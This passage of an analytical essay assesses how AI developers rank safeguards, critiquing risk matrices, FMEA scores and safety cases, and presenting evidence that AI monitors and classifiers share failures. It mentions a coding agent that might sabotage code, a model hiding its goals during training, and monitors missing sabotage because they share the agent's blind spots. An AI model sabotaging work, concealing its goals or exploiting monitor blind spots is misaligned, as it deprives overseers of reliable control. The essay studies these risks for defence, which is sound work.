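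The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Anthropic replies in its change log that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That is true, but without a promise to pause at a set point, outsiders can no longer check whether the company has paused when it said it would.

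The industry recommendations also rely on arguments instead of fixed levels of protection. For a model that crosses the weapons threshold described above, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic accepts that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

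An argument of this kind is close to a safety case. Feakins and colleagues sketch one as a diagram whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events, one in which the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and one in which it hides its own goals during training. Each event has claims about what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards, each supported by evidence. If some evidence turns out to be wrong, a reader can follow the diagram upwards to see which claims it affects.

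Anthropic published something similar for its Claude 4 model, and the Frontier Model Forum cites it as an example. Anthropic explained the design of the safeguards, why it considered the residual risk low enough, and what had to stay in place to keep the risk that low. Since February 2026, its policy has also required Risk Reports. The first assesses several kinds of catastrophic risk, based on both the models' capabilities and their safeguards.

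Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Most of the AI safety cases they reviewed focus on the decision to release a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of that development. Safety engineers therefore start the case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service.

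This criticism matters for choosing safeguards, because a company that starts its safety case shortly before release can compare only the measures it can still add, such as a classifier or identity checks. By then, filtering the training data would be expensive, and it is too late to avoid a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Even so, a case that covers the whole life of a model would not rank the measures. In their example, Feakins and colleagues assume that developers cannot remove all weapons knowledge from the training data. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback, and then trains it further to reason about its safety rules. The developer may have to accept that the human feedback makes the model more inclined to flatter its users. The example records each decision and a side effect, but it does not estimate how much risk each step removes, so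 a reader cannot tell whether the second round of training reduced risk more than better filtering would have. Feakins and colleagues present the example only as a basic illustration, and they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI.

Ziosi and colleagues note that safety cases were designed for mature technical systems and lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. If unforeseen dangers are the main problem, a longer and more careful safety case could make people more confident without making the model safer.

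### Where the practice departs from risk standards

Safety standards define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, but both SaferAI and Ziosi et al. find that AI developers mostly measure capability. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight hours. An aircraft designer can judge a safeguard by how much closer it brings the design to that limit. AI developers find it harder to justify or adjust a safeguard, because their thresholds are not tied to particular accidents.

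Many developers also report marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline may be a competitor's model or the company's previous one, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then climb unnoticed. For example, if each new model were 10% riskier than the one before, the risk would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

Developers also don't usually explain how they add up separate risks. If a company accepts any risk below 1%, it could approve five independent risks just under that limit (again, invented numbers) without recognising that the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 5%.

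The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses some of these gaps. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires companies to leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss something and safeguards that people get around. Developers' own frameworks often omit such a margin. The code also requires companies to estimate risks and explain why they went ahead with a release, but it accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as in percentages and euros. A company can therefore meet the requirement by rating a risk as moderate both with and without a new classifier, even though those ratings don't show how much the classifier helps.

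Collman and colleagues looked for numbers in the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a way to assign probabilities to its risks. The companies also did not allow adequately for dangers they had missed. Collman and colleagues compare managing these risks to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines you can detect is only part of the problem.

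Collman and colleagues give highly persuasive AI as one example. Anthropic recognised the risk but left it out of its commitments because researchers did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept the omission if Anthropic had argued that the risk was below a stated percentage. They want developers to publish their estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the residual risk they will accept, along with their reasoning.

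Collman and colleagues want the figures published largely so that critics can challenge them, though companies might object to publishing for the same reason. Their review is now partly out of date, since Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to assess the overall level of risk. But the company's July 2026 policy still uses phrases such as "significantly more likely", which don't specify what level of risk it would accept.

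### Removing the hazard

Chin described the hierarchy of controls, an order of preference for safety measures, in five steps. The international safety guide that Ziosi and colleagues use has three. Designers first make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices against the remaining hazards, and only then rely on instructions and warnings. The order reflects how each measure can fail. A depot that stores no petrol cannot have a petrol explosion, but an automatic trip can break and an operator can ignore a warning sign.

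For an AI model that a company still intends to build, the nearest equivalent to stopping the activity is removing dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering can keep knowledge of complex scientific subjects out of a model, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. A company therefore cannot assume that a measure near the top of the hierarchy will work better than one lower down. The Frontier Model Forum also describes experiments with narrower models, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge to help with biological weapons. It is unclear how well this prevents a model from working out the missing knowledge.

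Not building a model is the only measure certain to remove its hazard. An ordinary risk assessment would list this option with the others, but developers treat it in their frameworks mainly as a last resort if safeguards prove inadequate.

### Rogero's case for a halt

Joe Rogero worked in reliability engineering and risk assessment at ExxonMobil before he turned to AI. His December 2025 essay for MIRI, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, argues for stopping and represents his own views. He begins with the risk matrix, on which engineers usually round likelihoods to the nearest factor of ten. Well-run American oil and gas companies may shut down a whole plant over a risk in the worst zone if nobody can reduce it. They may tolerate a risk in the next zone temporarily, but only if they monitor it closely while they arrange a remedy.

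The highest risk that such companies routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. This is about the average American's risk of dying in a car crash, and it matches the top line of the British grid for petrol tanks. People sometimes accept more. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, but everyone involved knows the danger and has decided that the work is worth it.

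Rogero then asks, as engineers usually do, what the worst credible outcome would be. For advanced AI, he takes this to be human extinction. No past cases exist for estimating its likelihood, so he uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. He thinks the true figure is much higher. Even at 5%, the risk is far beyond the range of an ordinary risk matrix.

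Rogero compares the survey's 5% with a limit from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. Calculations put it within his limit, so he could stay. The survey's figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. Rogero concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work at once and not resume until its best experts agreed on a much lower figure.

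He doubts that safeguards could contain a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Restricting what a new system can access would be wise, but he does not expect it to reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. A science of artificial minds that let developers predict and change a model's motives might reduce the risk by one or two orders of magnitude, but he sees little prospect of it within a few years. The remaining option is an international ban on building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

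Rogero guesses that a ban would cut the risk by one or two factors of ten, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by one more. Starting from 5%, his guesses give these figures:

| Measures in place | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Ban | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Ban and alignment research | 0.005% to 0.05% |
| Compton's limit | 0.0003% |

Even the lowest result is about 17 times Compton's limit, and Rogero does not think that humanity can reach it.

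Rogero argues for removing the hazard, but he still ranks measures by how much risk they remove. As usual with such rankings, each measure's score depends on which one comes first. In the table, the ban removes at least 4.5 percentage points and the research removes less than half a point. But if research could cut the risk tenfold without a ban, doing it first would also remove 4.5 points. Rogero would probably reply that the research cannot succeed in time unless a ban slows development. In that case the two measures depend on each other, and scoring them separately makes little sense.

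### Objections to the numbers and to the halt

Rogero lists several problems with his comparison. The 5% is the total risk from a whole field, while a refinery's limit applies to one source of risk in one year. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI and the future people whose lives AI might improve or prevent. If the 5% were spread evenly over 50 years, an invented but generous assumption, it would come to about 1 in 1,000 a year. Each person alive would then face ten times the risk that a refinery accepts for a single death.

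Experts' answers about an unprecedented event are weak evidence, but even rejecting the survey figure altogether would not show that the risk meets Compton's standard, which requires a probability below about 1 in 330,000. The lowest estimate from earlier forecasting tournaments, a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, is over 30 times that limit. The forecasters might well have given a lower figure for extinction, since they were asked about disasters that some people would survive.

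Another objection is that the method fails for extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of extinction appears to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would forbid every release. They turn to the British ALARP rule, which lets a developer proceed once reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth. This answers someone who would stop work over a one-in-a-trillion chance. But the rule also sets an upper limit, beyond which no benefit justifies the risk, so it does not answer Rogero, who claims that AI development is far above that limit.

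Supporters of AI development can also argue that its benefits justify a higher risk. Anthropic says it weighs the benefits against the risks in its Risk Reports. NASA's astronauts accept a large risk on similar grounds, but they volunteered, and most of the people an AI disaster would kill have not.

Even people who accept Rogero's numbers may think a halt is unachievable. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. This is an argument against stopping alone, whereas Rogero wants an agreement that binds everyone. The two positions partly overlap, since Anthropic also promises to follow its stricter recommendations in some situations where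 it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

The remaining disagreement is whether countries would agree to a ban and keep to it. Rogero calls efforts to secure an agreement the most cost-effective option, but his figure of one or two factors of ten applies to a ban that already exists. The value of campaigning for a ban also depends on the chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban would remove 90% of the risk and a campaign has a 2% chance of achieving it. The campaign then removes 1.8% of the risk on average, so a safeguard that reliably removed 5% for the same money would be better value. The campaign would be better value if its chance of success were above about 6%.

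A successful ban would also leave today's models in use. Rogero supports measures against the harm these models can do, such as helping people make weapons. A company that runs a coding agent would still have to decide whether to pay for the monitor or the allow-list first.

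## Do the scores give a correct and repeatable order?

A company that uses scores to choose between the monitor and the allow-list assumes that the more useful mitigation gets the higher score, and that another competent team would rank them in the same order. Researchers have been able to check both assumptions because engineers and hospital staff have long used these methods.

### Reversed orders on a risk matrix

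A risk matrix can put two risks in the wrong order even when everyone knows exactly how large they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "likely" begins at a probability of 0.1 and that losses from 1 to 10 share one severity band:

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 9 | 0.81 | Lower |
| B | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | Higher |

The matrix ranks B above A, although the expected loss from A is about seven times as large.

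The same thing can happen on the British grid for petrol tanks. An explosion that would kill ten people and is expected once in 1.1 million years is rated "broadly acceptable". One that would kill two people and is expected once in 900,000 years falls in the row above, where the operator has to keep looking for further measures. Yet the first explosion would kill about four times as many people per year on average.

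Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics and reported four limitations:

- Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes.
- They can give the smaller risk the higher rating. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than chance.
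- Organisations cannot allocate money effectively among countermeasures on the basis of the categories.
- Nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and different users may give the same risks opposite ratings.

A small grid with two equal bands on each scale helps to explain the low figure in the first result. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, the user can be certain of the order of two risks from their ratings only when one is high on both scales and the other low on both, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise the two risks have the same rating, or their order depends on where they lie within their cells. The matrix may still order some of these pairs correctly, but the user can't tell which.

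A matrix can do worse than chance when probability and loss move in opposite directions. In this invented example, the bands split at a probability of 0.5 and a loss of £5 million:

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate on both | 0.4 | £3.5m | £1.4m | Low |
| Frequent and small | 0.6 | £1.5m | £0.9m | Medium |
| Rare and large | 0.1 | £6.5m | £0.65m | Medium |

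The largest risk gets the lowest rating. A manager who used the matrix to compare it with either of the others would always be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, describes this pattern as quite common, because many organisations face a mixture of frequent small harms and rare large ones. The coding agent presents such a mixture, because harmful requests are frequent and sabotage is rare.

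Cox derived his results from three rules for colouring a matrix, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. Risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as possible. A small change in probability or impact should not turn a red risk green. Companies do not always follow such rules. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of papers on oil and gas matrices. Most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

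The rule about red and green means that no cell in the lowest likelihood band may be red if that band runs down to zero. However bad the harm would be, the band includes risks smaller than some green ones. A company that colours "very unlikely, human extinction" red in such a grid has broken the rule. It could give the band a lower limit, as the British grid does at 1 in 100 million, but it would then need a reason to believe the risk is above that limit.

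These reversals matter less when the estimates are already rough. The error in the petrol example is a factor of four, which is small compared with the usual uncertainty about how often a tank explodes. For AI the error could be much larger, because the top severity band may have no upper limit. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the highest level of harm began at a million deaths, so it would include both a disaster that kills a million people and the extinction of all eight billion, which is 8,000 times as many deaths.

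### Multiplying scores that only show an order

Risk priority numbers have a similar fault. Each is the product of three ordinal scores, which show order but not distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but it need not be twice as bad. LOPA also multiplies, but it uses frequencies and probabilities, and 0.02 accidents a year is twice as many as 0.01.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) draws on earlier work by Bowles, an engineering author, to describe two problems with multiplying the scores. First, three scores from 1 to 10 make 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products. The products 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations, which may carry quite different risks. Second, small changes in a score have uneven effects. A failure with a severity score of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one with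 a severity score of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second to only 216.

Changing one score by a single point can change the order. In Chambers's factory vehicle table, the sensor attack ranked last with a total of 160, despite its severity score of 10. If its occurrence score had been 3 instead of 2, its total would have been 240 and it would have ranked second.

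The order also depends on how much harm or frequency each point represents. The published totals put the route-planning fault slightly ahead of the attack. But suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of severity means three times as much harm and each extra point of occurrence means twice the frequency. The attack scores three points higher on severity and two points lower on occurrence, so it would do 27 times as much harm and happen a quarter as often. It would then carry almost seven times as much risk, even before accounting for its being harder to detect.

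### Three ways to rank the same recommendations

Even a matrix that made no mistakes would leave many ties. Banu, Hoseyni and Cordiner (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methodologies Applied to Hazard and Operability Studies in High-Hazard Industries*, carried out a HAZOP of a hypothetical gas terminal in Australia and made 20 recommendations. Eight of these addressed scenarios with a residual risk score of 8, and seven addressed scenarios with a score of 12. To separate them, Banu and colleagues tried three methods from decision analysis:

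- In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare the options in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, and a calculation turns their answers into weights.
- TOPSIS ranks each option by how close it is to the best possible result and how far it is from the worst.
- PROMETHEE adds up how strongly each option beats the others and subtracts how strongly the others beat it.

These are four of the 20 results:

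| Recommendation | Residual risk | AHP rank | TOPSIS rank | PROMETHEE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip to stop the inlet vessel overfilling | 15 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Inspect ageing pipe and replace the thinnest section | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Automatic pressure trip on the next vessel | 4 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Alarm for loss of steam heating | 6 | 18 | 18 | 1 |

AHP and TOPSIS agree on all 20 places, but this is no evidence that they are right. TOPSIS used the AHP weights as its only input, so it had to give the same order. (The AHP ranks above follow the paper's calculated weights. Its summary table prints a somewhat different order.)

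PROMETHEE used the same weights, so its order is surprising. In the published figures, an option gets more points the more narrowly it wins a comparison. The overfill trip has by far the largest weight but gets only 25 points from all its comparisons, while the steam alarm gets 723 points for narrowly beating another alarm. PROMETHEE should give a clear win at least as many points as a narrow one, so this looks like a calculation error. Banu and colleagues warn that the method takes a lot of effort and is "quite error prone".

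AHP checks whether judgements are consistent. Someone who judges A three times as important as B, and B three times as important as C, should judge A nine times as important as C. Banu and colleagues' first set of comparisons had an inconsistency ratio of 70%, when the limit is 10%. They thought those judgements were appropriate, but made them less extreme until the ratio reached 9%. This reduced the largest weight, which belonged to the best measure, from 0.29 to 0.12, although they had learned nothing new about the terminal.

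They recommend AHP or TOPSIS for 20 or more recommendations and PROMETHEE for fewer than ten that are hard to tell apart. They see little value in ranking fewer than five. They chose AHP as the best method for the gas terminal, although it tied with TOPSIS at 16 points in their scoring. None of the three rankings accounted for a recommendation's cost or used a second risk score to estimate how much risk it would remove.

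### Hospital teams that analysed the same process

A ranking is not much use if it depends on who produced it. In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from two hospitals in the same English health trust. Each team used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), with the same three scores as the factory vehicle table, to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The teams divided the process into similar main steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that the teams had different priorities.

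Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This difference doesn't prove that the teams exaggerated, because hospital staff leave many incidents unreported. One comparison found that reporting systems caught only about 6% of the harm found in a review of patients' records. But the teams should probably have listed missed doses, which were common even in these incomplete reports.

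*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One group of five staff did a structured what-if analysis, in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong. Another group of five, with the same mix of professions, did a healthcare version of FMEA. Both groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

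| | What-if group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The groups agreed even less about priorities. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and none of the 12 had a full match on the what-if group's list. The FMEA group had found two of the three risks that the what-if group chose as most important, but had not rated them as high.

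Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way. If few of the fish in a second catch carry tags from the first, the lake must hold many more fish than they have caught. Potts and colleagues estimated that there were 190 risks in total, of which the two groups together had found about 110. This method assumes, among other things, that every risk is equally easy to find. If some are much harder to think of, 190 is probably too low.

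The experiment cannot show why the groups disagreed, because they differed in people, method and time. None of the ten participants had used such methods before, and nine wanted more time. More experienced groups might have agreed more.

They might also have missed the same risks. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The task diagram covered only work under the service's own control. Teams that start from a diagram like this are likely to miss the same risks, so agreement between them would not show that their lists were complete.

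### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Professional analysts agreed on more than the hospital staff did. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams came from regulators, consultancies, research institutes and a university. They had the same documents, a site visit and the chance to question the plant's staff. Their lists of hazards differed in detail, but all seven teams found the most important ones.

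The teams' estimates were much further apart. One team expected the arm that connects a truck to the plant to break or come loose about once in 270 years, and another expected it once in almost 7 million years. Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings, such as different assumptions about the length of a pipe. Teams also used different failure records, or took different figures from the same record.

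The organisers then gave every team the same pipe lengths, number of deliveries and similar facts, and the teams recalculated. Lauridsen and colleagues say the spread fell to a factor of roughly 10 to 100, except for the truck's arm, where it was still 14,000. One team had included causes it could only guess at, such as a truck driving off too early. The summary slightly understates the remaining spread, because their own figures for a burst truck tank still differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

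Despite this, the six teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on the order. All six put the burst truck tank last. Four put a failure of the ship's unloading arm first, and the other two chose a broken pipe. This is the best evidence that a ranking can hold up even when the estimates behind it are bad. However, the comparison covered only the two ends of the list, and each team estimated that its most likely accident was at least roughly 10,000 times as frequent as its least likely one. Safeguards that compete for the same budget will usually be much closer together. The teams also drew on a common set of failure handbooks, which would make their rankings more alike.

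The seventh team counted the independent barriers that would have to fail before each accident. It ranked the burst truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. The ship's arm had four barriers and the truck tank had one or two, but counting them ignores how strong each one is. A company that judged its AI systems by the number of safeguards around them would make the same mistake.

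The teams also disagreed about consequences. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance within which people might die ranged from 570 metres to 3,800 metres. A local planner who hired one team would not have seen this disagreement, and an error range from that team might not have shown it either. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between teams.

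### Repeating the analysis on an AI system

Chambers reports only one team's scores for the factory vehicle, so his table isn't enough to tell whether other engineers would put the same failure first. Murray and colleagues did a partial repeat with their ransomware scenario, but neither the human specialists nor the language model ranked any safeguards.

The hospital and ammonia results do not apply directly to AI. Agreement may well be worse for AI, because the ammonia teams differed by factors of thousands even though they could look up how often pipes break. But an AI company can run experiments that a chemical plant cannot. If two teams disagree about whether the monitor misses 10% or 50% of sabotage, testers can plant 200 pieces of sabotaged code and count how many the monitor catches. They cannot use this test to find out how often the agent would attempt sabotage at work.

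A repeatability test would need few staff and little time. Potts and colleagues needed ten staff and one day. An AI company could give several teams the same description of its coding agent and the same budget, keep them apart and compare which measures they would buy. Comparing these choices is easier than judging whether two lists of risks match. The two researchers who compared the London lists agreed only moderately at first on what matched. If each team can choose two of four measures, two teams that choose at random will pick the same pair one time in six, so the company would need much more agreement than that.

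### Whether the discussion matters more than the score

Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices, arguing that they keep a workshop on track and start a discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, and he agrees with most of what Cox and other critics have found. But he thinks the critics examine the matrix in isolation from how people use it. He compares this with a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how patients take the drug.

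This is a fair reply to Cox, whose results concern what a matrix does with the numbers entered into it. A sensible team might notice that the sensor attack ranked below a planning fault and overrule the table. The reply is weaker against the hospital studies, in which real staff used the methods and still reached different priorities.

The hospital researchers also value the discussion. Potts and colleagues suggest that raising awareness of risks may do as much for safety as identifying them. All ten of their participants thought the workshops had found realistic hazards. Four of the five in the FMEA group, but only one in the what-if group, said the workshop had changed how they understood the risks in their work. Shebl and colleagues think a team can list possible failures without scoring them, and they worry that staff will try to lower the numbers instead of protecting patients. If these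 researchers are right, a company should hold the workshop, but it has no reason to buy a safety measure just because it scores highest.

The exact order would matter less if a few measures removed most of the risk. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, describes a what-if study that found 102 risks. The study team judged that their top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the estimated risk. A hospital that could carry out all 20 would not need to rank them. But the risk estimates came from the same exercise, and a second team might have chosen a different 20.

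Questionnaires can show that staff found a workshop useful, but not that it made anyone safer. Potts and colleagues point out that it would be hard to separate the effect of an analysis from the effects of other changes in a hospital. An AI company could isolate the effect better by randomly assigning staff to score the scenarios together, discuss them without scores, or work alone. Each group or person would then choose safeguards within the same budget, and testers would attack copies of the agent, each protected by one of these selections. If the safeguards chosen by the groups that only discussed the scenarios worked as well as those chosen by the groups that scored them, and both worked better than those chosen by people working alone, that would be good evidence for the defenders' reply, though only for the kinds of harm that testers know how to stage.

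## Do AI safeguards fail independently?

Even teams that agree on every score can badly overestimate their protection if their safeguards tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, so the other nine techniques add no protection to the first.

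### When multiplication is valid

LOPA multiplies the safeguards' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs). This is correct only if each one is a conditional PFD, which is the chance that a safeguard fails in the cases where the initiating event has happened and the earlier safeguards have already failed:

chance that A and B both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed

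Safeguards A and B are independent if B fails just as often when A has failed as when A has worked. In that case, the engineer can use B's ordinary probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the two safeguards share a weakness, the ordinary PFD is too low.

The usual reason is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards together, such as a power cut that stops both an alarm and a shutdown valve. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats the shared cause as a separate term:

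chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the chance that a shared cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q₁ and q₂ are each 0.01 and c is 0.001. The chance that both barriers fail is then 0.0011, which is 11 times the 0.0001 given by multiplying q₁ and q₂. Cutting q₁ and q₂ tenfold would lower the total only to about 0.001, while removing the shared cause would lower it to 0.0001.

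### The factory vehicle and the coding agent again

Chambers estimated that the factory vehicle would have 0.000001 collisions a year, against a target of 0.00001. This estimate used a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 for the LiDAR system. If the LiDAR system instead failed half the time when the anomaly detector had failed, the estimate would rise to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005 collisions a year, five times the target.

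The remote override and the emergency stop button also both depend on the operator, so a cautious engineer would count only one of them as a safeguard.

| Assumption | Collisions per year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| All four safeguards are independent | 0.000001 | One tenth |
| No credit for the stop button | 0.00001 | Equal |
| LiDAR system fails half the time when the detector has failed | 0.00005 | 5 times |
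| Both corrections | 0.0005 | 50 times |

The figure of one half is an assumption, and good data could rule it out. Two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. If tests showed that the LiDAR system missed only 1% of all navigation errors, there would be 0.00001 collisions a year even if the detector missed all the same errors, which is exactly the target. Chambers reports no such tests.

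The detector may also depend on the initiating event, a change in factory conditions. If it was trained on data similar to the main AI's, the change would affect it too, so its PFD in this scenario could be far above 0.1.

For the coding agent, shared weaknesses change which safeguard the company should buy. The original worksheet assumed that a monitoring model would halve the risks from outside actions and sabotage, which made it the best value. Suppose that the monitor shares most of the agent's blind spots, perhaps because the company built both on the same model, and removes only 10% of each risk. It then removes 1 + 2 = 3 points for 3 units of cost:

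| Candidate measure | Risk removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| Network allow-list | 3 |
| Refusal classifier | 2.4 |
| Human code review | 2 |
| Monitoring model | 1, down from 5 |

The monitor drops from first place to last. It would have to remove more than 30% of both risks to rank first again. A company with exactly 10 units to spend could ignore the question, because the allow-list and code review were already its best purchase.

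### Programs written separately

Software engineers argued about independence long before language models. Some hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. (Leveson later helped to develop STPA.)

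Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

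If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The students had made similar mistakes without talking to one another. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

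Knight and Leveson point out that they tested only one small program. They conclude that the versions may be less reliable together than the simple calculation predicts, but not that extra versions are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the programming language did not remove the overlap in failures.

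Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for over half of all failures. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

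### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A company that upgrades both its agent and its monitor might therefore increase the overlap between their errors.

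Adding more models does little to help when their errors overlap this much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked different small models to estimate quantities and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The number of independent estimates that N such models are worth is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

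so 30 models are worth only about 1.65. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not reveal which one.

These results make independence between AI safeguards unlikely, but they don't give a conditional PFD. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their figures don't show how often one model fails when the other has failed. To estimate a conditional PFD, researchers need to run the safeguards themselves on the same dangerous actions.

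Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this with 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as an agent deleting a live database. Yang compared a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, with language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
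|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one language model missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. This is the same fraction as in the pessimistic calculation for the factory vehicle, although the systems are very different. Choosing models from different companies gave no clear advantage once Yang could confirm which versions had answered.

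Together, the rules and the language model came close to the result predicted by multiplying their failure rates. However, the developers had tuned the rules on some of these actions and patched them after seeing others. Safeguards that fail independently can also be weak. The rules missed 53% of a separate collection of 87 actions, most of which were in areas the rules did not cover.

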